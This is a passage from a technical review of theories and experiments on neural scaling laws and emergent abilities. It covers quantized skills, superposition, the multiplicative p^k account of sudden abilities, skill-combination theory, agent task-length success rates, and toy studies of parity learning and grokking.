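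The theory also doesn't explain why larger networks should generalise. A quantum can be an isolated fact or an algorithm that works on unlimited new cases, and both count the same in the formula. Michaud and colleagues point out that memorising sums becomes very inefficient as the numbers get larger, which favours learning arithmetic instead. But this observation is about arithmetic, and the power law would still hold if every quantum were a memorised fact.

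### Why a network might learn each piece abruptly

The quantization model assumes that networks learn each quantum all or nothing. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, can produce nearly this behaviour. In their setting, a fixed "teacher" network with a single layer of P units supplies the right answers. Its p-th unit responds to the input x along a direction v_p and adds a_pσ(v_p·x) to the output.

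A "student" network with one layer of units learns to imitate a "teacher" network from a stream of new examples. Each teacher unit represents one skill, and the weight of the p-th unit, a_p, is proportional to p^(−β), with β above ½.

The student learns the teacher's units one at a time, roughly from largest weight to smallest. It makes almost no progress on the p-th unit until a time proportional to p^β, then learns it comparatively quickly. The total squared error nonetheless falls as a power law in training time t, with exponent (2β − 1)/β, until the student runs out of units.

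When β = 1, the p-th unit has a weight proportional to 1/p and takes time proportional to p to learn. Until the student learns it, the unit adds an amount proportional to 1/p² to the squared error. If the student learns the first unit after one hour, it has learned ten units after ten hours. The remaining error is then proportional to 1/11² + 1/12² + …, which is about 0.095. After a hundred hours, this sum is about 0.00995. Ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the error, so the error falls as 1/t.

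The abruptness comes from a feedback effect. Let q measure how well a student unit's direction matches that of a teacher unit, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. For one simple choice of σ, Ren and colleagues show that early in training q grows at a rate of about 8aq², where a is the teacher unit's weight. The solution is

q(t) = 1 / (1/q(0) − 8at)

In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically gives a q of about 0.001. The critical time is 1/(8aq(0)). Halfway there, q has reached only 0.002. It reaches 0.01 after 90 percent of the critical time and 0.1 after 99 percent. q grows continuously, but almost all of the visible progress comes at the end. Units with smaller weights take longer because the critical time is inversely proportional to a.

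Extra units have a different role here than in theories of averaging. The student needs only slightly more units than there are teacher units to learn, enough that for each teacher unit, one student unit starts out pointing in a suitable direction. That student unit then learns the teacher unit, while the surplus units stay close to zero. The student's output is still a sum of many contributions, but each supplies a different part, and the others cannot make up for a missing one.

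The proof requires strong assumptions. The inputs must be random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, the teacher's directions must be at right angles to one another, and there must be far fewer teacher units than input dimensions. Ren and colleagues also chose a σ for which a student unit gets very little training signal until it roughly matches a teacher unit, so the long delay before each step results partly from that choice. They did not assume that the skills develop independently, but proved that the student's units barely affect one another while they are small and that a skill drops out of the remaining error once the student has learned it.

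### A model that can be solved exactly

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, traced abrupt learning to the layered structure of networks. Their model already contains a function g_k for each skill and only has to learn how strongly to use it:

f(x) = a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + …

The numbers a_k and b_k stand for parameters in two successive layers. Training changes a_k at a rate proportional to b_k, and b_k at a rate proportional to a_k. If both start near zero, neither changes much at first, but each then speeds up the other. The strength of the skill, R_k = a_kb_k, follows an S-shaped curve towards its target value S:

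R_k(t) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2ηp_kSt))

Here η is the training step size and p_k is the frequency of the skill, again proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed. The k-th skill appears at a time proportional to k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the second skill takes 2.6 times as long to appear as the first, and the tenth takes about 25 times as long.

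Summing over the skills gives the same exponents as the quantization model: α for parameters and α/(α+1) for both data and training time. Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent of α/(α+2) for computation, which they define as parameters multiplied by training time. With α = 0.4, ten times as much computation reduces the loss to 68 percent of its earlier value, even when the computation is split optimally between parameters and training time. The optimal split multiplies the parameters by 2.6 and the training time by 3.8, so the number of examples per parameter should rise by almost half. In the Chinchilla results, the optimal ratio instead stays roughly constant at 20 tokens per parameter.

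With one constant set from the first skill, the formula predicted when small networks trained on an artificial task would learn the next four. It did so even though a real network has to discover the functions that the model contains from the start. Nam and colleagues suggest that this difference matters little when the skills' frequencies are widely spaced, because the network can finish learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next. The model cannot represent skills that interact non-linearly, so it does not cover synergy.

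### Why data might divide into pieces

None of these theories explains why a task such as predicting text consists of separate pieces, or why the frequencies of those pieces follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes an explanation based on percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters.

Brill treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Continuing a sonnet, writing Python code and choosing a chess move require different functions, so some links are missing. Brill treats the links as random. When only a small share of neighbours are linked, all the clusters of connected points are fairly small. Above a critical share, one giant cluster dominates. Near that threshold, cluster sizes vary widely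 and follow a power law. On a grid of six or more dimensions, the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to 1/k². Each cluster acts as a quantum, and the sizes correspond to α = 1.

The account also covers data above the threshold, which do not divide into discrete pieces. There, a network approximates one large function more and more finely, which gives a power law without separate skills. Even near the threshold, a network learns Brill's quanta less abruptly than those of Michaud and colleagues. It can devote more or less of its capacity to each cluster, so its error on that cluster falls gradually. The data can therefore consist of discrete pieces even if the network never learns any of them suddenly.

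Brill argues that real data should lie near the threshold because people choose problems worth learning. Far below the threshold, the data resemble random noise and a network can only memorise them. If the data are far above it, the answer depends on too many things at once for a network to learn efficiently. This argument is plausible, but the position of any real dataset remains a free parameter. Brill tested the theory only on artificial clusters, predicting each value from the nearest known one. The results matched the formulas, which confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about text or neural networks.

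The comparison with language models is also inconclusive. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, but Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, and a later reanalysis of their runs gave 0.37. The theory predicts a model-size exponent of 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, or about 0.39 if capacity is proportional to the network's width. The 0.39 prediction is close to the measured 0.35, but Brill leaves open which measure of capacity is right.

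### Smooth improvement without steps

A different theory derives a power law without assuming that the network adds new skills as it grows. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, while widths are at most a few thousand. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a signal for one token also slightly activates others.

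In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect in a small network that had to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct it. They controlled how many features the network represented by changing a training setting. With little superposition, it represented only the most frequent features. The loss was then the total frequency of the features it left out, as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

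With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. In a network 1,000 units wide, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03, which gives a squared overlap of about 0.001, and doubling the width halves that square. The loss accordingly fell as 1/m, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than the rest. Under strong superposition, then, a wider network represents the same features with less overlap.

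Averaging also reduces squared error in proportion to 1/width, but it does so by cancelling errors. Here, interference between different features falls because a wider network has more space to keep them apart. Liu and colleagues note that the averaging explanation applies mainly to overparameterised networks, while language models have many more features than dimensions.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory on four families of released language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. This is a more demanding test than those of the quantization model, because the theory predicts an exponent of about 1 in advance, whereas α can take any positive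 value. But the theory covers only how models represent tokens. The layers in between also contribute to the loss, and Liu and colleagues suppose that this contribution falls at a similar rate, but they have no theory of it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, extended the idea to training time. They trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features, some much more frequent than others. A network with room for every feature learned the frequent ones first and had learned about 400 partway through training. Networks with room for 512 or fewer improved on all the features together, and their loss fell roughly as 1/t whatever the frequencies. For one set of frequencies, this exponent was more than ten times that of the network with enough room.

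This advantage lasts only through the middle of training, because a network with too few dimensions eventually reaches a loss it cannot get below. Chen and colleagues do not know why the exponent is close to 1. They also used fixed random directions for the features, whereas a language model learns its own.

### What a smooth total can hide

These theories produce similar curves from different processes. In Ren and colleagues' example with β = 1, a series of abrupt steps adds up to a loss that falls as 1/t. Chen and colleagues get nearly the same curve from a network that improves on everything at once.

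This ambiguity can also arise without superposition. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare a two-layer model with a one-layer model that learns the same components. In the one-layer model, every component starts to improve immediately and approaches its target along an exponential curve. In the two-layer model, each component barely changes at first and then rises steeply. The total loss can follow the same power law in both models. For networks with room for every feature, Chen and colleagues derive an exponent from exponential curves like those of the one-layer model. If all the features have the same importance and their frequencies are proportional to k^(−1.4), the exponent is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The S-shaped curves of the 2024 model give exactly the same value.

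The exponent of the total loss curve depends on how the frequencies are spaced, not on whether each component's curve is gentle or steep. Suppose that a component's loss depends only on its frequency multiplied by the training time. After 2.6 times as much training, component 2k is as far along as component k was before, because its frequency is 2.6 times lower. There are now twice as many components at each stage, each with 1/2.6 of the weight, so the total loss is 2/2.6, or about 76 percent, of what it was.

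Neither a smooth total loss nor a successful fit to a power law is therefore evidence of whether particular abilities change suddenly. To find out, researchers have to track the parts of the loss separately. Chen and colleagues could do this because they had defined the 1,024 features themselves, but no such list exists for a language model.

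## Theory of how gradual gains produce a sudden ability

If a task requires k steps to all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^k. For ten steps, that is 0.1 percent when p is 0.5, 35 percent when p is 0.9, and 90 percent when p is 0.99.

### The curve that multiplication produces

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), connected this formula to scaling laws. In their model, each step is one token of an answer, such as a digit of a sum. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). If that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, then

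accuracy on k steps = p^k = exp(−k × (c/N)^a)

Here a is the exponent and c is the number of parameters at which the loss per token is 1. The power law is only an example, and the argument holds for any smooth decline in loss.

Suppose that a model with one billion parameters gets half of its steps right, and that ten times as many parameters divide the loss per step by 2.25, as in the fit by Muennighoff and colleagues. At one, ten, a hundred and a thousand billion parameters, a single step then succeeds 50, 73, 87 and 94 percent of the time, while a task that needs ten correct steps succeeds 0.1, 5, 25 and 54 percent of the time. Plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, the single-step curve rises from the start and then levels off, while the ten-step curve stays near zero before it rises. A short test makes the start look even flatter. With a true accuracy of 0.1 percent, a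 model has a 90 percent chance of getting all of a hundred questions wrong, so it appears to lack the ability.

The formula explains why an ability appears late better than it explains why the ability then improves steeply. Adding steps moves the curve to the right on the logarithmic axis but leaves its shape unchanged. With the exponent used here, 0.353, doubling the parameters adds at most 9 percentage points to accuracy, however many steps the task has. If the loss per step fell tenfold with every tenfold increase in parameters, accuracy on the ten-step task would rise from 0.1 to 50 to 93 percent over two such increases. A large jump between two models of similar size therefore requires the loss on individual steps to fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

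### Two readings of the same formula

Schaeffer and his co-authors conclude that the scoring rule creates the jump. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right. The same outputs show steady improvement when scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring additions and deletions, an answer of k tokens, each correct with probability p, contains k(1 − p) errors on average. A ten-token answer therefore averages five errors when p is 0.5, one when it is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99.

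Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the formula and concludes that the jump is real. An athlete's jumping height may grow steadily with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can invalidate the steps after it, so a ten-step task may be worth nothing to the user until all ten steps are right. Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* adds that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and knew of no study that measured whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

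Under both readings, scores should rise steadily when partial credit is given for each correct step, so rescoring cannot show which is right. It shows that the steps improved gradually, but a user who needs a complete answer still sees the ability appear at a threshold. Under both readings, a forecaster who knew the number of steps and the trend in p could also predict that threshold from small models. Windows on Theory doubts that this helps much in practice, since for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into predictable steps before solving it.

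Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance rewards surface similarity more than correct reasoning. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar problem with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores 1.5. A model that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Such a score may therefore improve smoothly before the ability appears.

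Some partial-credit metrics do not simply count correct steps. Wei and colleagues found that three tasks in which models write out an answer still showed a jump under several metrics that reward partial matches. But two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, respond non-linearly to errors. BLEU multiplies the rates at which runs of one, two, three and four words match a reference text, so an answer with no matching run of four words can score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate per token caused sharp changes in both metrics. The three jumps are therefore consistent with gradual gains, but they do not establish that the gains were gradual.

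### Errors that cluster and errors that models repair

The p^k formula assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is false for language models but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

If errors cluster in certain problems, a model with the same average accuracy per step completes more problems. Suppose its accuracy per step is 1 on half of all ten-step problems and 0.8 on the rest. It completes 55 percent of the problems, compared with 35 percent if its accuracy were 0.9 on all of them. If all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, it would complete 90 percent. Clustering therefore lifts the flat part of the curve and makes the threshold look less abrupt.

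Correcting mistakes has a larger effect. A model that makes a mistake on one step in ten completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, it fails on only one step in a hundred and completes the task 90 percent of the time. If larger models become better at checking their work, their success on the whole task can therefore rise quickly even if they make mistakes as often as before.

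In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solved the formula for task length. If accuracy per step, p, is constant and the model does not correct its errors, its success rate falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

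To test the assumptions, they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and most were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would not happen until turn 69. Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer. It fell further when they planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. This second effect persisted in larger models, but not in models trained to reason at length before answering.

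When one mistake makes later ones more likely, the added mistakes mainly reduce partial credit. They have little effect on an all-or-nothing score, because the run has already failed at the first error. A model that has made no mistakes so far is more accurate than average on the next turn, so multiplying the average accuracies of the turns underestimates how often a model completes the whole run.

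Larger models completed longer runs even though the task needed no extra knowledge. One possible explanation is that a larger network contains redundant circuits whose errors average out, which would raise p. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by combining several outputs from the same model, but did not reproduce the gains from size. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because redundant circuits could cancel errors that would otherwise appear in every output, and combining outputs can't remove those errors.

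Tests of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, show how hard it is to check the formula from success rates alone. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, which is the continuous version of p^k. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so 50 percent becomes 25 percent. Under this model, the task length for an 80 percent success rate should be 0.32 times the length for a 50 percent success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably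 falls during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that these curves cannot support that conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve as a falling rate. Running each task twice gives more information. If every task has a constant rate, and the mix of difficulties is the same at all lengths, succeeding twice at one task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. In METR's first dataset, the five most advanced models were more likely to succeed twice at one task than once at a task twice as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this counts against a falling rate, but it may only mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. In a later version of the data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

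*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared curve shapes for 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, p^k, fitted best in 28. In the others, success had a threshold or cliff, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length. A constant p cannot produce that pattern. Some tasks also have no natural number of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the formula as a starting point for mathematical puzzles, but notes that solving one often takes a single correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation.

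### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that competence on combinations of skills lags only slightly behind competence on the individual skills. The lag would be much larger if success on a combination were simply the product of the success rates on each skill. Their theory infers competence on skills from the loss on whole texts.

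They picture language as a large set of skills and a far larger set of short texts. Each text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from the set. Their example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Working out who "they" are requires grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions about each text test whether the model has understood it. The model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them.

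The theory relies on scaling laws rather than a model of training. Under these laws, the excess loss on new text, the part above the irreducible minimum, falls as a power law. With the Chinchilla exponents, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve it. Arora and Goyal also assume that the error rate on the questions tracks the excess loss to within a factor of about 1.1. They prove a much weaker result, that where the excess loss is ε, there is some question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees only an error rate of at most 20 percent on that question, and halving the loss lowers this limit by less than a third.

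The main theorem concerns where the mistakes fall. A model may be weak at particular skills, so one cannot assume that its mistakes are spread evenly. But each text draws its skills at random, so a wrong text also involves many unrelated skills, and this limits how far the mistakes can pile up. Suppose that a share θ of texts contain a serious mistake and each text needs s skills. Pick any share α of the skills as the worst ones, and let q be their share of all the links between wrong texts and the skills those texts need. Such a concentration is practically impossible, for q above α, if

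s × [q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α))] > H(θ)/θ

with H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). H(θ) reflects how many different sets of texts could be the wrong ones, and the bracket reflects how unlikely it is that random links favour the worst skills so heavily. If 5 percent of texts are wrong and each needs eight skills, the worst fifth of the skills can account for at most 66 percent of the links. It follows that at least 80 percent of skills go wrong in no more than about 17 percent of their texts.

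Regrouping the texts extends the result to combinations of skills. If the model improves until it gets 2.5 percent of texts wrong, and the texts are paired at random, at most 5 percent of the pairs contain a text it gets wrong. Each pair of texts needs sixteen random skills, which can be treated as eight random pairs of skills. The numbers in the theorem are then the same as before, so at least 80 percent of skill pairs go wrong in no more than about 17 percent of cases.

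If the excess loss falls by a factor of m, the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for combinations of m skills. One tenfold increase in scale is enough for pairs, two for groups of four and three for groups of eight. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should handle most groups of eight skills well. There are about 10³² such groups, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

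This is consistent with the p^k formula because the two theories measure competence differently. Arora and Goyal count a mistake in a text against every skill the text needs, even if only one was at fault. Suppose each text needs eight skills and the model applies each correctly 99 percent of the time, independently. It then understands 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, of the texts, so its measured competence is 92 percent for any single skill, any pair, or all eight together. The score for a single skill already includes errors in the other seven, so combining the skills doesn't lower it further. Arora and Goyal regard their measure as a conservative lower bound on what the model can do with a skill.

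The result depends on the assumption that texts mix skills at random. If they do, almost every new text contains a combination of skills that was absent from the model's training data, so a low loss on new text implies success with new combinations. If real texts mostly repeated a few familiar combinations, a model could reach the same loss by mastering those and fail at the rest. The theory takes the low loss from the scaling law and does not explain how the network achieves it. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as finance or mathematics, but cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each one.

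The guarantee also covers only combinations no larger than those in ordinary texts. It does not cover a fifty-step calculation, which is unlike anything people normally write down, and the p^k formula may still apply there. The theory does not predict sudden abilities. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because they think performance on most tasks improves gradually. Their account explains why a wide range of combined skills should arise soon after the basic ones, without training on each combination.

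### When a component itself appears suddenly

The p^k formula produces a late but smooth rise because p rises smoothly. Suppose instead that nine steps of a ten-step task already succeed 99 percent of the time and the tenth always fails. If the tenth step's success rate jumps to 99 percent, success on the whole task jumps from 0 to 90 percent. The partial-credit score rises much less, from 89 to 99 percent of steps correct. Researchers who see only that score could easily mistake a new component for a gradual gain.

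A component may appear suddenly because it has a minimum size. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* gives the example of an electronic circuit that adds one to any 8-bit number, which requires some minimum number of logic gates. A slightly smaller circuit could handle all 7-bit numbers, which are half the cases, so giving partial credit makes the jump smaller. Language models may not have such a jump at all, since there is evidence that they do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb, which training can add gradually.

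Learning a missing link between known facts can have a similar effect. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) derives conditions under which one linking fact suddenly makes many inferences possible in linear networks. For example, someone may know how the people in each of two groups of five rank by height but be unable to compare people across the groups. Learning that the shortest person in one group is taller than the tallest in the other settles all 25 comparisons between the groups.

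The loss itself can also change suddenly. Windows on Theory gives the example of learning parity, where a network must tell whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on without being told which inputs matter. Its error and loss both drop abruptly, although the weights on the relevant inputs grow more gradually beforehand. Wei's blog post reports that when language models write words in the phonetic alphabet, their loss bends sharply as the models get larger. Multiplying probabilities cannot produce such a bend, because the loss on a complete answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the total bends sharply, the loss on at least one token must too.

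## Experiments on small networks trained on known tasks

When researchers invent a task, they can list the skills it requires, which no one has done for ordinary text, and check directly how a network's contributions combine. The networks that learn these tasks are also small enough to analyze in detail and take little enough compute to train hundreds of times, so researchers can distinguish a real effect from chance.

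### Averaging and synergy in networks that compute x²

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained networks with a single layer of N units to compute x² from x. They used 1,000 seeds at each of nine widths between 1 and 50 units. With a smooth σ, the median squared error fell as 1/N, the rate the averaging theorems predict. With a σ made of straight segments, the error fell as 1/N⁴ at first and then as 1/N.

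After training, networks with up to four units fell into several distinct groups with different errors. In the best two-unit networks, the units were mirror images, one responding to wx + b and the other to −wx + b. Any tilt in one unit's curve cancels the tilt in the other's, so the combined curve is symmetric about zero, like x². Most two-unit networks could reach this arrangement only by luck. With ten or more units, the groups merged into a single peak of errors, and different runs gave similar results.

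Liu and Tegmark distinguish two benefits of width. Averaging, which they call ensembling, is a benefit that anyone could get by training two half-sized networks separately and combining their outputs. Synergy is whatever the full-sized network achieves beyond that. To estimate the benefit of averaging, they drew two losses at random from the half-width runs and combined them:

L = 1 / (1/L₁ + 1/L₂)

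For example, if two networks each have a loss of 0.01, the estimated loss for the pair is 0.005. Two-unit networks had much lower losses than the estimate for a pair of one-unit networks, and four-unit networks had slightly lower losses than the estimate for a pair of two-unit networks. At 20 and 40 units, the losses matched the estimates. This suggests that the smallest networks gain from synergy, while the wider ones gain only from averaging.

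One weakness of the comparison is that it never averages the outputs of two real networks. The formula assumes that the two networks' errors are independent, but the errors inside Liu and Tegmark's wide networks were not. When they sorted the units into mirror-image pairs, almost every pair in networks of 10, 30 and 50 units could reproduce x² well by itself. But the pairs made such similar errors that the three networks seemed to contain only about one, two and three independent pairs. Going from 10 to 50 units should then divide the error by about three, not by five as the 1/N law predicts. In a note on the paper's first page, Liu and Tegmark concede that "the theory in this paper is questionable" but write that the empirical results still stand.

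Averaging cannot remove errors that all the pairs share. When Liu and Tegmark replaced x² with x⁴ or some other curves, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, or seemed about to stop. They suspect that shared errors were the cause, though the wide networks may also have been harder to train.

The width at which synergy gives way to averaging probably depends on the task. In networks that multiplied two to five numbers together, the error fell faster than 1/N before it settled into that rate, and Liu and Tegmark attributed the faster fall to synergy. A language model could therefore be wide enough to average on easy predictions but too narrow on hard ones, and the boundary cannot be found from experiments on x². Liu and Tegmark also note that if a model's width grows as the cube root of its parameter count, a loss proportional to 1/width has a parameter exponent of 1/3, close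 to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. They allow that this may be a coincidence. Even if it is not, the theory of superposition also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, so the match would not show that averaging is the cause.

### Five hundred subtasks and one smooth curve

To test their theory of quanta, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of ones and zeros. The first 500 bits indicate which of 500 subtasks to perform, and the other 100 are data. Every subtask has its own fixed set of three data bits, and the right answer is whether an odd number of them are ones. The network has to learn from examples which of the 161,700 possible sets each subtask uses. The frequency of the k-th subtask is proportional to k^(−1.4), so the most common one accounts for about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest for about one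 in 17,000.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one layer of 10 to 500 units and, in a separate series, varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different scales, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the total loss fell smoothly, in line with the power laws the theory predicts. The results were noisier when they varied the number of parameters, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a small network learns.

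The contributions combine here by accumulation across subtasks and synergy within each subtask, not by averaging. Subtasks accumulate because learning each one removes its own share of the loss. The bits within a subtask are synergistic because knowing two of the three gives no information about the answer.

Nam and colleagues tested their solvable model on a smaller version of the same task, with five subtasks and 32 data bits. A network trained on one subtask learned it about 22 times more slowly than the formula alone implied. The constant they set from the first subtask corrects for this delay, and it worked even for the last subtask, which should take about 13 times as long to learn as the first. They obtained an equivalent result with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

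These experiments confirm that many abrupt gains can add up to smooth overall improvement. They cannot show that this happens in language models, because the experimenters built both the separate subtasks and the power law into the data. On the parity task, a network's loss on any example is either high or close to zero, depending on whether it has learned the subtask, but Michaud and colleagues found no such split in language models' losses on individual tokens.

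### Progress behind a flat curve

A plateau in error followed by a drop could mean that the network makes no progress for a long time and then finds the solution by chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this on single parity tasks with 10 to 30 inputs, of which two to four mattered. Every training step used new random examples, so the networks had nothing to memorise. Fifteen network designs, some with only one unit, learned the task under every combination of settings, given a suitable step size. In almost all of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

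Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search as the explanation. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same weights finished at about the same time even when they were trained on different examples. Beyond a certain point, widening the network stopped speeding up learning, whereas running more random searches in parallel would keep reducing the time needed to find the answer.

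Training instead amplifies a weak signal that is present from the start. In a simplified case that Barak and colleagues analyse, a single unit begins with the same weight on every input. If two of 101 inputs matter, the average update to each relevant weight is about a hundred times as large as the update to an irrelevant one. Any single example is mostly noise, but the signal adds up over many examples. If four inputs matter, the signal is about a hundred times weaker, and it takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples to pick it out. The weights move steadily throughout the plateau, but accuracy barely changes because the network cannot predict parity until it responds to all the relevant inputs together.

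Averaging matters in this account, but the average is over training examples, not units. Barak and colleagues also prove that networks as narrow as theirs cannot learn parities in the kernel limit, where units hardly change during training. Training has to build the right features, and the resulting ability depends on synergy among them.

Whether a plateau appears depends on the network's design as well as the task. Two of the fifteen designs, both with 100 or more units and a σ that raises its input to a power, improved steadily from the beginning. The same ability can therefore appear suddenly in one network and gradually in another, so suddenness is not necessarily a property of the ability itself.

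### Grokking

In some experiments, a network answers every training example correctly but only much later, often abruptly, begins to succeed on new ones. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right while failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

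Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does this. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. To answer a + b, it gives each candidate c a score close to a weighted version of

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum uses only five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single cosine barely separates that answer from the closest wrong one, which scores 0.998. If all five cosines are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6, because the cosines are high at different wrong answers and largely cancel there when added.

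Although this cancellation resembles averaging, synergy describes the network better, because it is a circuit with identifiable parts that are not interchangeable. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing every frequency except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Of the network's 512 main units, 433 worked mostly on a single frequency, including 44 on k = 14. Each frequency also depends on products of signals from both numbers, which neither number could supply alone.

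Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could track its growth. They measured the loss in two altered versions of the network, one that kept only the five frequencies and one that removed them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums without the circuit. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the five frequencies raised the loss on the training sums more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit even for answers it had memorised. Accuracy on new sums stayed low until pass 9,400, then jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000 as the memorised solution faded.

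Weight decay, a routine part of training that steadily shrinks every weight, appears to drive the change, because the circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never grokked. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that hampers the general one until training removes it. The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a long process, and a new mechanism can form gradually. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circular features arise in a two-layer network through a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which parts of the network succeed because they had favourable starting weights.

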